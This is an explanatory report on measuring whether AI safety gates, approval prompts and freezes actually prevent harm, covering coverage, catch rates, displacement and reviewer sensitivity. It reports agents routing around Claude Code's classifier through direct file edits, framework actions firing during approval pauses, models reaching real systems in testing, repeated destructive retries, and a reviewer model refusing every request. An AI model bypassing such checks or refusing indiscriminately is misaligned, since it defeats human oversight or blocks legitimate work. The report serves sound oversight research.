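# Testing whether AI safety gates and freezes work

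## What gates and freezes are, and what it means for one to work

Safety gates and freezes restrict an artificial intelligence (AI) system or the people who build and run it. A gate blocks an action until a rule, a program or a person allows it. A freeze halts a whole class of activity for a set time or until some condition is met. Software companies place gates before single commands, code changes and new model releases. Governments and AI developers have used freezes to stop a public service or a type of testing.

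These measures matter more now that AI agents are in wide use. An agent is a program built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages. An agent's bad command takes effect at once, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does damage only if somebody acts on it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the usual remedy, keeping a human "in the loop", does not guarantee reliable oversight. An organisation can install a gate, log thousands of approvals and still suffer the harm the gate was meant to prevent.

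### Gates, sign-offs, freezes and waiting periods

Most gates sort actions before a person sees them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an approval gate that checks each action first against a list of prohibited actions, which it blocks, and then against a list of permitted ones, which it allows. Only actions on neither list go to a human. For example, the gate might allow a request to read a file, block a command to wipe a database, and hold an email to a customer until a person approves or rejects it.

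The reviewer is whoever or whatever decides at the gate. An automated reviewer is a program, such as the one in the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a classifier checks the agent's commands and blocks those it rates as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment.

Human sign-off is a gate at which a named person must approve an action. In Claude Code's manual mode, for example, a proposed command runs only after the programmer sees it and clicks to approve. A notice is weaker. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends blocking irreversible actions, such as deleting data or sending money, until somebody approves them, but it lets an agent go ahead with recoverable ones if it notifies the user, who can undo the result. The book calls this second arrangement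 a "soft gate", but it is not a gate by the definition used here, because the action has already happened when the user reads about it.

In an early example of a freeze, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and announced an investigation (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*). Companies also freeze their own work. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests of its models after some of the models reached real systems during testing. It resumed the tests in 2026 with hardened test environments and live monitoring.

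A waiting period is a fixed delay between finishing a model and using it for a stated purpose. For example, Anthropic said in November 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

### Three questions for an evaluator

An evaluation of any of these measures answers three questions:

- Does it prevent the harm it targets?
- Does the decision come in time?
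- How much useful work does it cost?

A gate can prevent harm and still block too much useful work. In the extreme case, a gate that refuses every request prevents all the harm that would have passed through it, but it also makes the system useless. *The Agent Knew* (2026) reports a less extreme case. Its gate combined a detector that reads a model's internal state with a check of the decisive fact before the agent acts. In live runs with one model, the gate cut the rate of unauthorised actions from 13.7% to 4.2%, but task success also fell by 4.6 percentage points, more than the limit the researchers had set before the test.

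Timing matters most when the harm can finish before the reviewer decides. Designers of physical security have long treated this as a race. Sandia National Labs' *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* describes a method called EASI, which estimates the probability that guards arrive before intruders finish their task. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) applies the same reasoning to software. In its worked example, the harm occurs after an average of 50 seconds and detection takes an average of 10 seconds. A countermeasure that takes effect at the moment of detection prevents the harm 83% of the time. With the same detector, a countermeasure that needs another 30 seconds prevents it 46% of the time.

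The decision delay is the time from a request or alarm to a decision that takes effect. When a gate blocks an action until there is a decision, a long delay means lost work but lets no harm through, because the agent sits idle. But some gates let the action go ahead by default after a time limit, and there a late decision has the same effect as an approval.

### From a written rule to a fall in harm

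People who defend a gate often claim that it has reduced harm, but their evidence shows only that the rule exists, that staff follow it, or that the gate has blocked something.

A rule's existence is weak evidence that anyone follows it. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the permission prompts switched off. Rules can also lapse without anybody deciding to drop them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a check in one of the author's own systems that barred code changes until someone had reproduced the fault. The check stopped enforcing anything when a program it relied on was missing from the machine.

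People may also follow a rule in form only. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if a human approves requests as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy states. A high approval rate does not show whether this is happening. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most prompts concern safe, routine commands, which a perfect reviewer would also approve. An evaluator needs the catch rate, the share of harmful requests reaching the gate that the reviewer refuses. The standard way to measure it is a seeded test, which places known harmful requests among ordinary ones and counts the refusals, as Anthropic did with paid testers in 2026.

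A count of refusals is also weak evidence of how much harm a gate prevents or how much harmless work it blocks, unless someone samples what was refused. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a company using auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a refusal, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". That may be right, but many of the refusals could be mistakes. Suppose 10,000 requests reach a gate and 100 of them are harmful. A reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest will refuse 90 harmful requests and 99 harmless ones. More than half of the refusals are then false blocks, meaning refusals of harmless requests. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* uses these rates in an example about a checker of security reports, and they are generous.

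Even a correct refusal may not reduce total harm. A backup might have made the refused deletion harmless anyway, or the agent might try again and succeed.

### The counterfactual and displacement

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the gate or freeze. Prevented harm is the harm in the counterfactual minus the harm that actually occurred, over the same population and period. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* adds that the actual harm must include any harm the control itself causes, for example when a blocked repair leaves a service down.

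Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so an evaluator needs a stand-in for it. The period before the measure began is the easiest to obtain and often the worst. In their study of the Italian ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria and France, which had no ban. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, recorded activity in the two comparison countries fell by roughly a fifth between late March and the days around Easter. Anyone looking at Italy alone would have seen a similar drop and could easily have attributed it to the ban instead of the holiday.

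Displacement occurs when harm or activity moves to another route, place or time instead of ending. After the ban, searches for virtual private networks and use of the anonymity network Tor rose in Italy, because both can get around a national block. These workarounds make a freeze less effective. They also make its effect harder to measure, because some of the people counted as cut off still have access. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, therefore restricts its main analysis to the first week.

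Criminologists have the longest record of measuring displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* summarises a review of 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects, which together checked for displacement 572 times. They found it in 26% of those checks. In 27% they found the opposite, a "diffusion of benefits" in which crime also fell where the project had not intervened. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, the amount of crime displaced was on average smaller than the reduction. The centre cautions that some displacement escapes detection, such as when offenders switch to crimes that victims rarely report.

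These figures are a poor default estimate for AI agents. Displacement is rare in crime partly because many offenders are casual. A shoplifter deterred by new security at the local shop will seldom travel across town to steal. An agent normally continues with its task after a refusal, often has several commands that produce the same effect, and loses only seconds by trying another. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, saw something close to this in tests of Claude Code's auto mode. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents edited the underlying files directly, and the classifier did not check file edits inside the project.

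### The basic formula

The share of harm that a gate prevents is a product of four shares, less whatever moves elsewhere:

**share of harm prevented = coverage × catch rate × share of decisions in time × share of refusals that hold − displacement**

Coverage is the share of harmful actions that the gate checks, and the catch rate is the share of those that it refuses. A refusal is timely if it takes effect before the harm. A timely refusal holds if the action does not later get through the same gate by a repeated request, an override or a change of mind. Displacement here is the share of the original harm that comes back by a path outside the gate. To avoid counting displacement twice, the evaluator should calculate coverage from the harmful actions that would occur without the gate, before anyone has adapted to it.

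Suppose a company's agents would cause 1,000 harmful actions a year without a gate, and all four shares are 90%. Of those actions, 900 reach the gate and the reviewer refuses 810. Of the refusals, 729 come in time and 656 of those hold. If one in ten of those 656 actions returns by another path, the gate has prevented 590 harmful actions, or only 59%, even though every share is 90%. The table, which also uses invented numbers, shows the effect of one low share before any displacement.

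| Case | Coverage | Catch rate | In time | Refusals that hold | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All factors strong | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 66% |
| Most harm bypasses the gate | 20% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 15% |
| The same, with a perfect reviewer | 20% | 100% | 90% | 90% | 16% |
| Most decisions come late | 90% | 90% | 20% | 90% | 15% |

The product can never exceed its smallest factor. If a company has 20% coverage, replacing a good reviewer with a flawless one raises the benefit by only 1.6 percentage points (from 14.6% to 16.2%, before rounding). Raising coverage to 60% would triple the benefit.

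Measured values can be this uneven. Ji and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not, and judged 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 36.8% never reached the classifier. Among the actions it did examine, it missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped. Multiplying 63% coverage by a 30% catch rate gives 19%, and 19% is also what the researchers measured from end to end. (Their coverage figure counts all the actions, harmful or not, so the match is partly luck.)

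Each factor has to be measured on the cases where the earlier steps succeeded. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* warns that multiplying separately estimated averages generally gives a wrong answer. Suppose a company finds that 90% of all its gate decisions arrive in time. The formula needs the rate among refusals, which could be far lower if reviewers approve routine requests in seconds but spend an hour on suspicious ones.

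Adding a second gate helps less when both gates can fail for the same reason. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of harmful requests would together miss 1% if their errors were unrelated. Suppose instead that 5% of harmful requests fool both reviewers for the same reason, perhaps because both read the same misleading summary, and that each reviewer independently misses 10% of the rest. The pair then misses about 6%. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) draws the same lesson from the protective systems of underground physics experiments, where even a small shared cause can account for most of the total failures when separate failures are rare.

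Other fields use similar reasoning. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) describes how engineers who design fire and gas alarms combine sensor coverage, the effectiveness of the response and the probability that the equipment fails. In public health, the idea goes back to a 1978 paper by T. Tanahashi of the World Health Organization. *Effective Coverage in Health Systems* reports that Tanahashi argued that access to a clinic is only one of several stages between a service and its benefit.

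### Turning an aim into a testable claim

"A human approves risky actions" is an aim, and almost any record would be consistent with it. A testable claim specifies the harm, the population, the comparison, the measure, the period and the result that would count as failure. Here is one way to write such a claim for an invented company with 60 software teams.

| Part | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Harm | An agent's command destroys customer data that staff cannot restore within an hour |
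| Population | All agent sessions with write access to live systems, in all 60 teams |
| Comparison | 30 teams, chosen by lot, need sign-off for commands that delete or overwrite data; the other 30 carry on as before |
| Measure | Incidents per 10,000 sessions, taken from database logs; tasks finished per team per week |
| Period | 1 January to 30 June |
| Failure | The incident rate with sign-off is less than 50% below the rate without it, or finished tasks fall by more than 5% |

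Counting incidents from database logs rather than the gate's own records includes harm that bypassed the gate. Choosing by lot where the gate applies lets the company estimate what would have happened without it. The limit on lost tasks prevents the company from declaring success with a gate that blocks everything.

The population of requests needs particular care because a catch rate depends on both the reviewer and the requests. Anthropic had reported that auto mode's classifier missed 17% of the actions it should have blocked in ordinary use. Ji and colleagues measured a miss rate of 81% on their deliberately ambiguous tasks. They attribute the gap to the different workload and see no contradiction. The claim that "the gate catches most dangerous actions" would therefore be true for ordinary use but false for the ambiguous tasks.

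All six parts have to be fixed before anyone sees the data, since a team that has already paid for a gate can usually find some measure that improved. *agent-risk* (2026) shows that such a choice can change the verdict. The researchers declared that they would approve a gate only if the statistical bounds put harm at no more than 25% of episodes and task success at no less than 37%. They then judged two gates by replay, which means running a proposed gate over recorded sessions to see where it would have acted. They also restarted the agent after refusals to find out what it did next. One gate passed and one failed, and live runs gave the same verdicts. If the researchers had assumed that each refusal ended the episode, they would have approved the gate that failed.

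Without the restarts, the recorded sessions were not enough to settle either case, and a good claim also allows for an inconclusive result. If the invented company expects only four incidents in six months, it cannot tell a halved rate from luck, so finding no difference would not show that the gate is useless. Before January, the company should work out whether it expects enough incidents to tell the difference. If not, it should lengthen the period or use a seeded test to measure only the catch rate.

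A freeze needs the same six parts, and the harm is the part evaluators most easily overlook. Italy's regulator imposed its ban to protect personal data. Kreitmeir and Raschky measured programmers' output and the use of tools for evading the block, so their results are evidence about the ban's burden on programmers and about displacement. Finding out whether the ban protected anyone's data would require a different measure.

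## Checking that the gate can stop the action

Once the claim is written down, the evaluator should test the gate's machinery before its reviewer, because even a perfect reviewer prevents nothing if actions go ahead whatever the reviewer decides. The machinery is also the cheapest part to test. An engineer can submit a harmless marked request, reject it, and check the target system to see whether the action happened anyway. This requires no paid testers and often no AI model.

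### Four conditions for a working stop

Many developers do not write their own gates. They use the approval, cancellation and timeout functions of an agent framework, a software library that runs an agent's plan and calls its tools. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether those functions do what their names suggest. Khan defines a working stop by four conditions:

- While a run waits for approval, none of its gated actions takes place.
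- An action that the reviewer rejects never takes place.
- Each action takes place at most once, even when the run resumes after a pause.
- After the framework reports a cancellation or timeout, nothing further from that run takes effect.

An action "takes place" when the software can no longer take it back on its own, such as when it hands an email over for delivery, not when it drafts the email. This definition makes each condition a yes-or-no observation. None of the four conditions requires anyone to decide on a request, so a gate that held every request forever would satisfy them all.

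Khan infers these conditions from the functions' names, practitioners' guides and documentation. For example, the documentation of LangGraph, one of the frameworks, describes a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input". No vendor promised the conditions as a formal specification, so Khan claims only that operators get less than the wording leads them to expect, and leaves it to the maintainers to say whether a given gap is a bug or a design choice.

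### Results from six frameworks

Khan tested LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. For each type of failure, Khan wrote the smallest program that could show it and decided beforehand what would count as a violation. The programs used no language model, which removed a source of randomness. They called ordinary functions that wrote a line to a log whenever an effect occurred, so Khan could tell from the log when each effect happened and how many times. Every verdict was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

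| Condition | Frameworks that failed |
|---|---|
| No gated action during the pause | All 5 that have a gate |
| No rejected action takes place | The same 5 |
| Each action at most once | 2 of the 5 tested |
| Nothing after a cancellation or timeout | All 6, in at least one set-up |

None of the six frameworks met the whole contract. CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no gate to test against the first two conditions, but it failed the fourth. The third row shows that three frameworks never repeated an action, so at least some of these faults are avoidable.

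The failures during the pause are the most serious, because a quicker reviewer cannot prevent them. In every failing test, the effect occurred before the framework returned control to anyone who could approve or reject the action. In one demonstration, a real web request arrived 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection. Khan also varied the pause from zero to two seconds, and the result did not change.

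One successful test is weak evidence that a gate works. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph and found that an action's position relative to the gate determined whether it could escape the pause. All 577 actions in one position escaped, and none of the 694 in other positions did. A developer who tested one of those 694 would have concluded that the gate worked. The test therefore has to use the workflow the company will run, on the version of the framework it has installed.

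Khan then connected four live models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks chosen because they tend to trigger the fault. In 215 of 1,200 runs (18%), the action took place during the approval pause. The rate was 44% for GPT-4o, 19% for Llama 3.3, 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for a DeepSeek model. The rates differ because some models produced the triggering plan more often than others. Whenever a model produced it, the action took place during the pause. GPT-4o had similar rates on two other frameworks, with 40% (121 of 300 runs) on LlamaIndex and 48% (143 of 300) on the JavaScript version of LangGraph.

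The 18% does not estimate how often the fault occurs in everyday use, and Khan has no production data on that. Khan also recorded GPT-4o and a Claude model on τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline customer service that other researchers wrote. The two models issued 71 batches of tool calls that included a gated action. None contained the main triggering pattern, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. A related and more severe pattern appeared in 9 of GPT-4o's 52 batches and in none of Claude's. A search of public issue trackers found 13 incidents of related failures, but nobody in them reported an action going through while a person was still deciding on it.

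Khan also proposes a fix, a separate program called SoundGate that must release each action before a tool can carry it out. Having a fix to promote gives Khan some reason to look for faults, but others can check the faults by running the test programs. When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate in place, no action got past it. That result depends on routing every tool through SoundGate, because any tool a developer forgets to connect can act without permission.

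### Following one action to its lasting effect

A framework is only one part of a company's gate. The gate may also include an approval queue, a script that carries out approved commands, and credentials that determine what the script can reach. Jarmak proposes an audit of the whole chain. The auditor follows one action through approval, any changes to the request, and dispatch, up to the lasting change in the target system.

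Next, the auditor breaks each component the gate depends on, one at a time, to see what happens. The auditor also tests rejections, edits, cancellations, timeouts, expired approvals and other routes to the same result. A rejected action must fail by every route. If an edit changes what a request does, the new version needs fresh approval. These tests should run in a contained environment, because if the gate fails on a live system, a real action goes through.

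Jarmak advises teams to decide beforehand what observation would prove that the reviewer has control. For a software release, the team might require that the approver can see the identifier of the exact version going out and can cancel the release before the first change to the live system. The test should use the approver's ordinary account, because an administrator's account may have powers that the approver lacks.

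Jarmak's own approval queue failed this audit. Some components were missing, so scripts could bypass the step where they should have waited for a person. The system also built commands without validating them, so the command that ran might not match the proposal the reviewer saw. This second fault is easy to overlook because the gate's log can look perfect. If a reviewer approved deleting one folder and the script deleted the folder above it, the log would still show a request, an approval and an execution in the right order.

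Jarmak built the queue to reserve certain decisions for people. Another of Jarmak's gates stopped enforcing its rule when a program was missing. Two failures in one author's systems are weak evidence of how common such faults are, but they do show that an evaluator should check what happens when part of the gate is missing. A gate that lets actions through in that state "fails open", and one that blocks them "fails closed".

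The audit also needs a record from outside the gate, because the gate's own log shows only that it issued refusals, not whether they blocked the action. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports a test of four coding agents in which one agent kept trying a destructive request after a refusal. The gate's log recorded seven refusals, and the log of the mock service behind it contained no such request, so the refusals had blocked the action.

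An absence of violations can also be misleading if the agents rarely attempt any. In the same experiment, agents working without a gate crossed the boundary in only 4 of 60 runs. At that rate, a set of 20 runs has a 25% chance of containing no crossings even without a gate. The evaluator can avoid this problem by deliberately submitting forbidden requests, or by using a task in which ungated agents often break the rule. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used such a task, in which agents needed a supervisor's approval before querying a US Food and Drug Administration database. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials. With enforcement, the system blocked every unapproved query.

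### What a perfect block rate leaves open

In that experiment, the refusal message included an instruction for the agent to keep requesting approval until a request succeeded. The system ensured that approval came before the query, but that doesn't show whether anyone had a good reason to approve it.

A simulated test of robots shows the same limitation more clearly. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm on a mobile base in a space shared with people. The robot's software requested medium-risk and high-risk actions, some with human approval and some without. The system blocked all of the unapproved requests with the gate in place and none without it.

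The researchers drew the approvals at random, so no person took part. They say that the experiment tests the mechanism, and they leave human judgment to a later user study. A reviewer who tossed a coin would approve about half of the most dangerous requests, and this gate would still score 100%. The score measures whether the gate carries out the reviewer's decisions, and a seeded test would be needed to measure how good those decisions are.

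The 100% also covers only requests that the rules had marked as needing approval. In a wider test covering several kinds of unauthorised action, the full system stopped 490 of 507. The other 17 broke rules that depended on context, for example by using a permitted skill in a setting where it was forbidden. In a separate comparison, removing the human gate but keeping the automatic checks lowered the share of unauthorised actions stopped from 97% to 79%. That difference measures the gate's contribution in the simulation better than the 100% does, because it excludes actions that the other checks would have stopped anyway.

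### Measuring coverage

A gate can stop every action that reaches it and still miss most of the harm. *Metis* (2026) describes a system for controlling agents' tool calls. It points out that an agent can often produce the same effect through tools with different checks, and concludes that a gate must report which paths it covers. The file edits that Ji and colleagues saw bypass Claude Code's classifier took one such uncovered path, and *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes the same gap.

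To find paths the gate doesn't cover, the evaluator should start with the systems where the harm would occur, such as a database, a payment ledger or a release history. These systems keep their own records of changes. The evaluator should look for a decision in the gate's log that matches each relevant change, and any change without one bypassed the gate.

Measuring a gate's coverage, the share of attempted harmful actions that reach it, has to include the actions the reviewer refused. Counting only the incidents that got through would make coverage look too low, because a good reviewer stops many of the harmful actions that reach the gate. Suppose agents attempt 100 harmful actions, 80 of them reach the gate, and the reviewer refuses 60. Of the 40 resulting incidents, 20 passed through the gate and 20 went around it. Counting only those incidents would put coverage at 50%, when it is actually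 80%.

Most companies will have too few incidents for this, but recorded attacks can make up for the shortage. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) applied several approval rules to the same 2,158 recorded runs. In 29 of these runs, an attack had succeeded and the researchers could link it to a particular action. The table compares three of the rules.

| When the gate asks for approval | Attack actions covered | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
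|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Before actions that change something | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| As judged by a session-aware rule, which also flags calls that could send out data the agent has read | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The agents and attacks were the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the rules. All 11 additional attacks in the 29 of 29 result depend on one modelling choice, treating a web page fetch as a possible way of leaking data. When the researchers treated it as ordinary reading, coverage fell back to 18 of 29. They also excluded 18 other successful attacks because they could not link them to a single action. If the gate had missed all of those, its coverage would be 29 of 47, or 62%. Waghmare and Sufi warn that the result is not a prevention rate, since nobody approved or refused anything in the replay.

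### Why a share of sessions is not a share of harm

Companies usually have figures on settings and sessions long before they have figures on harmful actions. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had, as of June, written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Of these rules, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. The share of users with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, so a coverage estimate from June would soon have been out of date.

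In addition, 62% of users had at some point either switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. That figure counts a person who did so for one afternoon the same as one who does it every day. The 25% of interactive sessions that start with prompts off is closer to what an evaluator needs, but it does not reflect later changes within a session.

These figures also describe manual approval, but since 14 August auto mode has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans. The very broad rules don't apply in auto mode, because they would let commands skip the classifier. Narrower rules still take effect before the classifier, and the broad ones apply again when the user switches to another mode. An evaluator therefore has to measure coverage separately for each mode.

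Even an exact count of the sessions that run with prompts on would not show what share of harmful actions occur in them. Suppose 250 of 1,000 sessions run with prompts off. If harmful actions are equally common in all sessions, 75% of them occur where prompts are on. If they are three times as common in the sessions without prompts, the figure falls to 50%. If they are only a third as common there, it rises to 90%. All three figures are upper limits on the share of harmful actions the gate covers, since some actions skip the gate even when prompts are on.

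Some developers switch off prompts because they are working in a disposable test environment, where an agent can do little damage. Others do it so that an agent can work unattended on a large task with access to real systems. It is hard to guess which case applies. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users gave the agent more freedom. Experienced users may set up safer environments, but they may also give the agent more consequential work.

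Counting all actions instead of sessions does not fix this, because serious harm comes from a small minority of actions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that only a tiny fraction of agent actions in Anthropic's study were irreversible. A gate could therefore examine 99% of actions and still miss most of the irreversible ones. By contrast, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, says that only a small share of its agents' actions reach its automated reviewer, because lists of permitted commands and sandboxes (isolated environments) already deal with many of the rest. If those lists and sandboxes are sound, the reviewer could still cover nearly all the actions that matter.

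The evaluator should therefore choose a class of action that could cause the harm in the claim, such as deleting customer data, and count every attempt, in every mode and by every route. For the invented company with 60 software teams, the database logs would record the deletions that went ahead, and the gate's log would record those that the reviewer refused. If 400 of 500 attempted deletions had a gate decision, coverage of that class would be 80%. The evaluator would then examine a sample of the deletions that had a decision and a sample of those that didn't, because the 100 that bypassed the gate might include most of the harmful ones.

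## Testing whether reviewers catch harmful requests

Once the evaluator knows how many harmful actions reach the gate, the next factor to measure is the catch rate. The gate's log is little help because it records an approval the same way whether the reviewer studied the request or clicked without reading it.

### What an approval rate can show

An approval rate alone isn't enough to tell whether users approve requests by reflex. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate in Claude Code as a sign that many users do, and it may well be right. But if 3% of requests were harmful, a reviewer who made no mistakes would also approve 97%. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%, and a reviewer who never read anything would approve 100%. Users who approve 97% refuse 30 requests in every 1,000, so in that case at least 29 of the refusals would be mistakes, and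 the harmful request may still have been approved.

Changes in the rate are also hard to interpret. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a rate of 93%. Users may have become less careful since then, or agents may have proposed fewer bad commands. Mitchell and colleagues add that approvals become worse evidence when developers also use them to train or evaluate agents, because a tired reviewer's approvals then count as successes.

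### How to run a seeded test

The evaluator starts a seeded test by collecting harmful requests that match the harm in the claim. Past incidents are a good source, but they are few and include only those that somebody noticed. Anthropic found 52 real cases in which its agent had overstepped, all from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The classifier missed 17% of these cases, but with so few, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

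The reviewer must also be able to work out the right answer. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automated reviewers of three programming agents on deliberately vague requests. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say that only the user's own files were in scope. Of the 143 actions that overstepped, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. When the researchers added the rules to the requests, the reviewers' miss rates on the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The original rates still matter because real users are often vague, but they are a reason to write clearer permissions before buying a better reviewer.

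A single debatable case can shift the measured catch rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who decided on every action refused 59.6% of these 7 actions. One of the 7 was an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful, and 30 of the 34 participants approved it. Without that case, the catch rate would have been 67.6%. The evaluator should therefore have several people label the cases independently before the test, and report results for each type of case.

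Next, the evaluator decides how often to insert cases. If harmful requests are common, reviewers will be more alert than in ordinary work. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people find a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do, and they raise fewer false alarms. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) measured this effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workflow, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers than when they searched for the same ones in a set where cancer was common.

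A company can copy this design. Suppose its reviewers handle 20,000 requests a month, 20 of them harmful. Adding 20 seeded cases a month would give 100 in five months, and still only about one request in 500 would be harmful. If reviewers caught 90 of the 100, the confidence interval would run from 83% to 94%. Inserting many more cases to keep reviewers alert can lead them to flag more harmless requests. In a simulated screening task, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding fake targets led people to find more real ones, but false alarms nearly tripled, to 20%. People became no better at telling targets from harmless images.

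The result also depends on what the reviewers know. If they know that the test concerns dangerous requests, it measures how well they can do when they try. To measure ordinary performance, the evaluator can tell them that an evaluation is under way without revealing what it measures or when. Airports are more open with their screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes a system that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of travellers' bags. Screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain. A permanent programme like this gives reviewers regular practice, so its results may not hold after it ends. The fakes also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that some projected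 images contain visible artefacts, and a screener could learn to spot those instead of weapons.

The seeded action must stay harmless even if the reviewer approves it. The simplest method is to change only the text that the reviewer sees, so that approval never runs the dangerous command. With an automated reviewer, the evaluator can resubmit recorded requests without executing them, as Yang and colleagues did. The evaluator should submit each case several times because the reviewer's decisions can vary. In Yang and colleagues' three passes over the same 24 harmful actions, Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16.

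Finally, the evaluator counts both catches and false blocks. The score should use the final decision. In another arm of Yan's study, a model left the decision on all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Counting each referral as a catch would have given a perfect catch rate.

### Sensitivity and willingness to refuse

A reviewer who refuses every request catches 100% of the harmful ones, so a high catch rate doesn't by itself show that a reviewer is good. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, explains why. Each request seems dangerous to the reviewer to some degree. Harmful requests tend to seem more dangerous than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap, so the reviewer has to choose a threshold and refuse requests that seem more dangerous than that. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also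 blocks more harmless ones. To catch more harmful requests while blocking fewer harmless ones, the reviewer has to get better at telling them apart.

The theory has a separate measure for each. Sensitivity, written d′, is the ability to tell harmful from harmless requests, and *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the standard formula. The criterion, c, measures reluctance to refuse, and *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* gives its formula. In the terms used here:

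**d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-block rate)**

**c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-block rate)]**

The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. It is infinite at 0% and 100%, so researchers adjust the counts slightly before applying it. If a reviewer refuses harmful and harmless requests at the same rate, d′ is zero, whether it refuses everything, nothing or a random half.

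Yang and colleagues saw something close to the refuse-everything case when they resubmitted Claude Code's recorded requests to a stronger model. The model declined to answer any of the 197 requests that needed a detailed second look, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a refusal. Misses therefore fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, which would have looked like a great improvement to an evaluator who counted only misses. But false blocks on a separate set of tasks rose from 23 to 134 of 224.

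The table applies the formulas to published rates. The first two rows come from Anthropic's earlier tests of auto mode, in which a quick check flags suspicious actions and a slower check reconsiders them.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False blocks | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, quick check only (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 8.5% | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| Auto mode, both checks (Anthropic) | 83% | 0.4% | 3.6 | 0.8 |
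| People deciding on every action (Yan) | 59.6% | 5.9% | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Claude Code, vague requests (Yang and colleagues) | 46% | 37% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Codex, vague requests (Yang and colleagues) | 7% | 10% | −0.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen Code, vague requests (Yang and colleagues) | 20% | 31% | −0.3 | 0.7 |

Auto mode's slower check made the system better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones but also more reluctant to refuse, so its catch rate fell. On the vague requests, all three products refused harmful actions about as often as harmless ones, and Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference.

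The rows can't be used to rank the reviewers, because d′ also depends on the requests. Anthropic took its harmless requests from everyday traffic, most of which is obviously safe, while the harmless actions in the vague tasks closely resembled the harmful ones. A fair seeded test needs harmless lookalikes, such as a command that deletes temporary files to go with one that deletes source code.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

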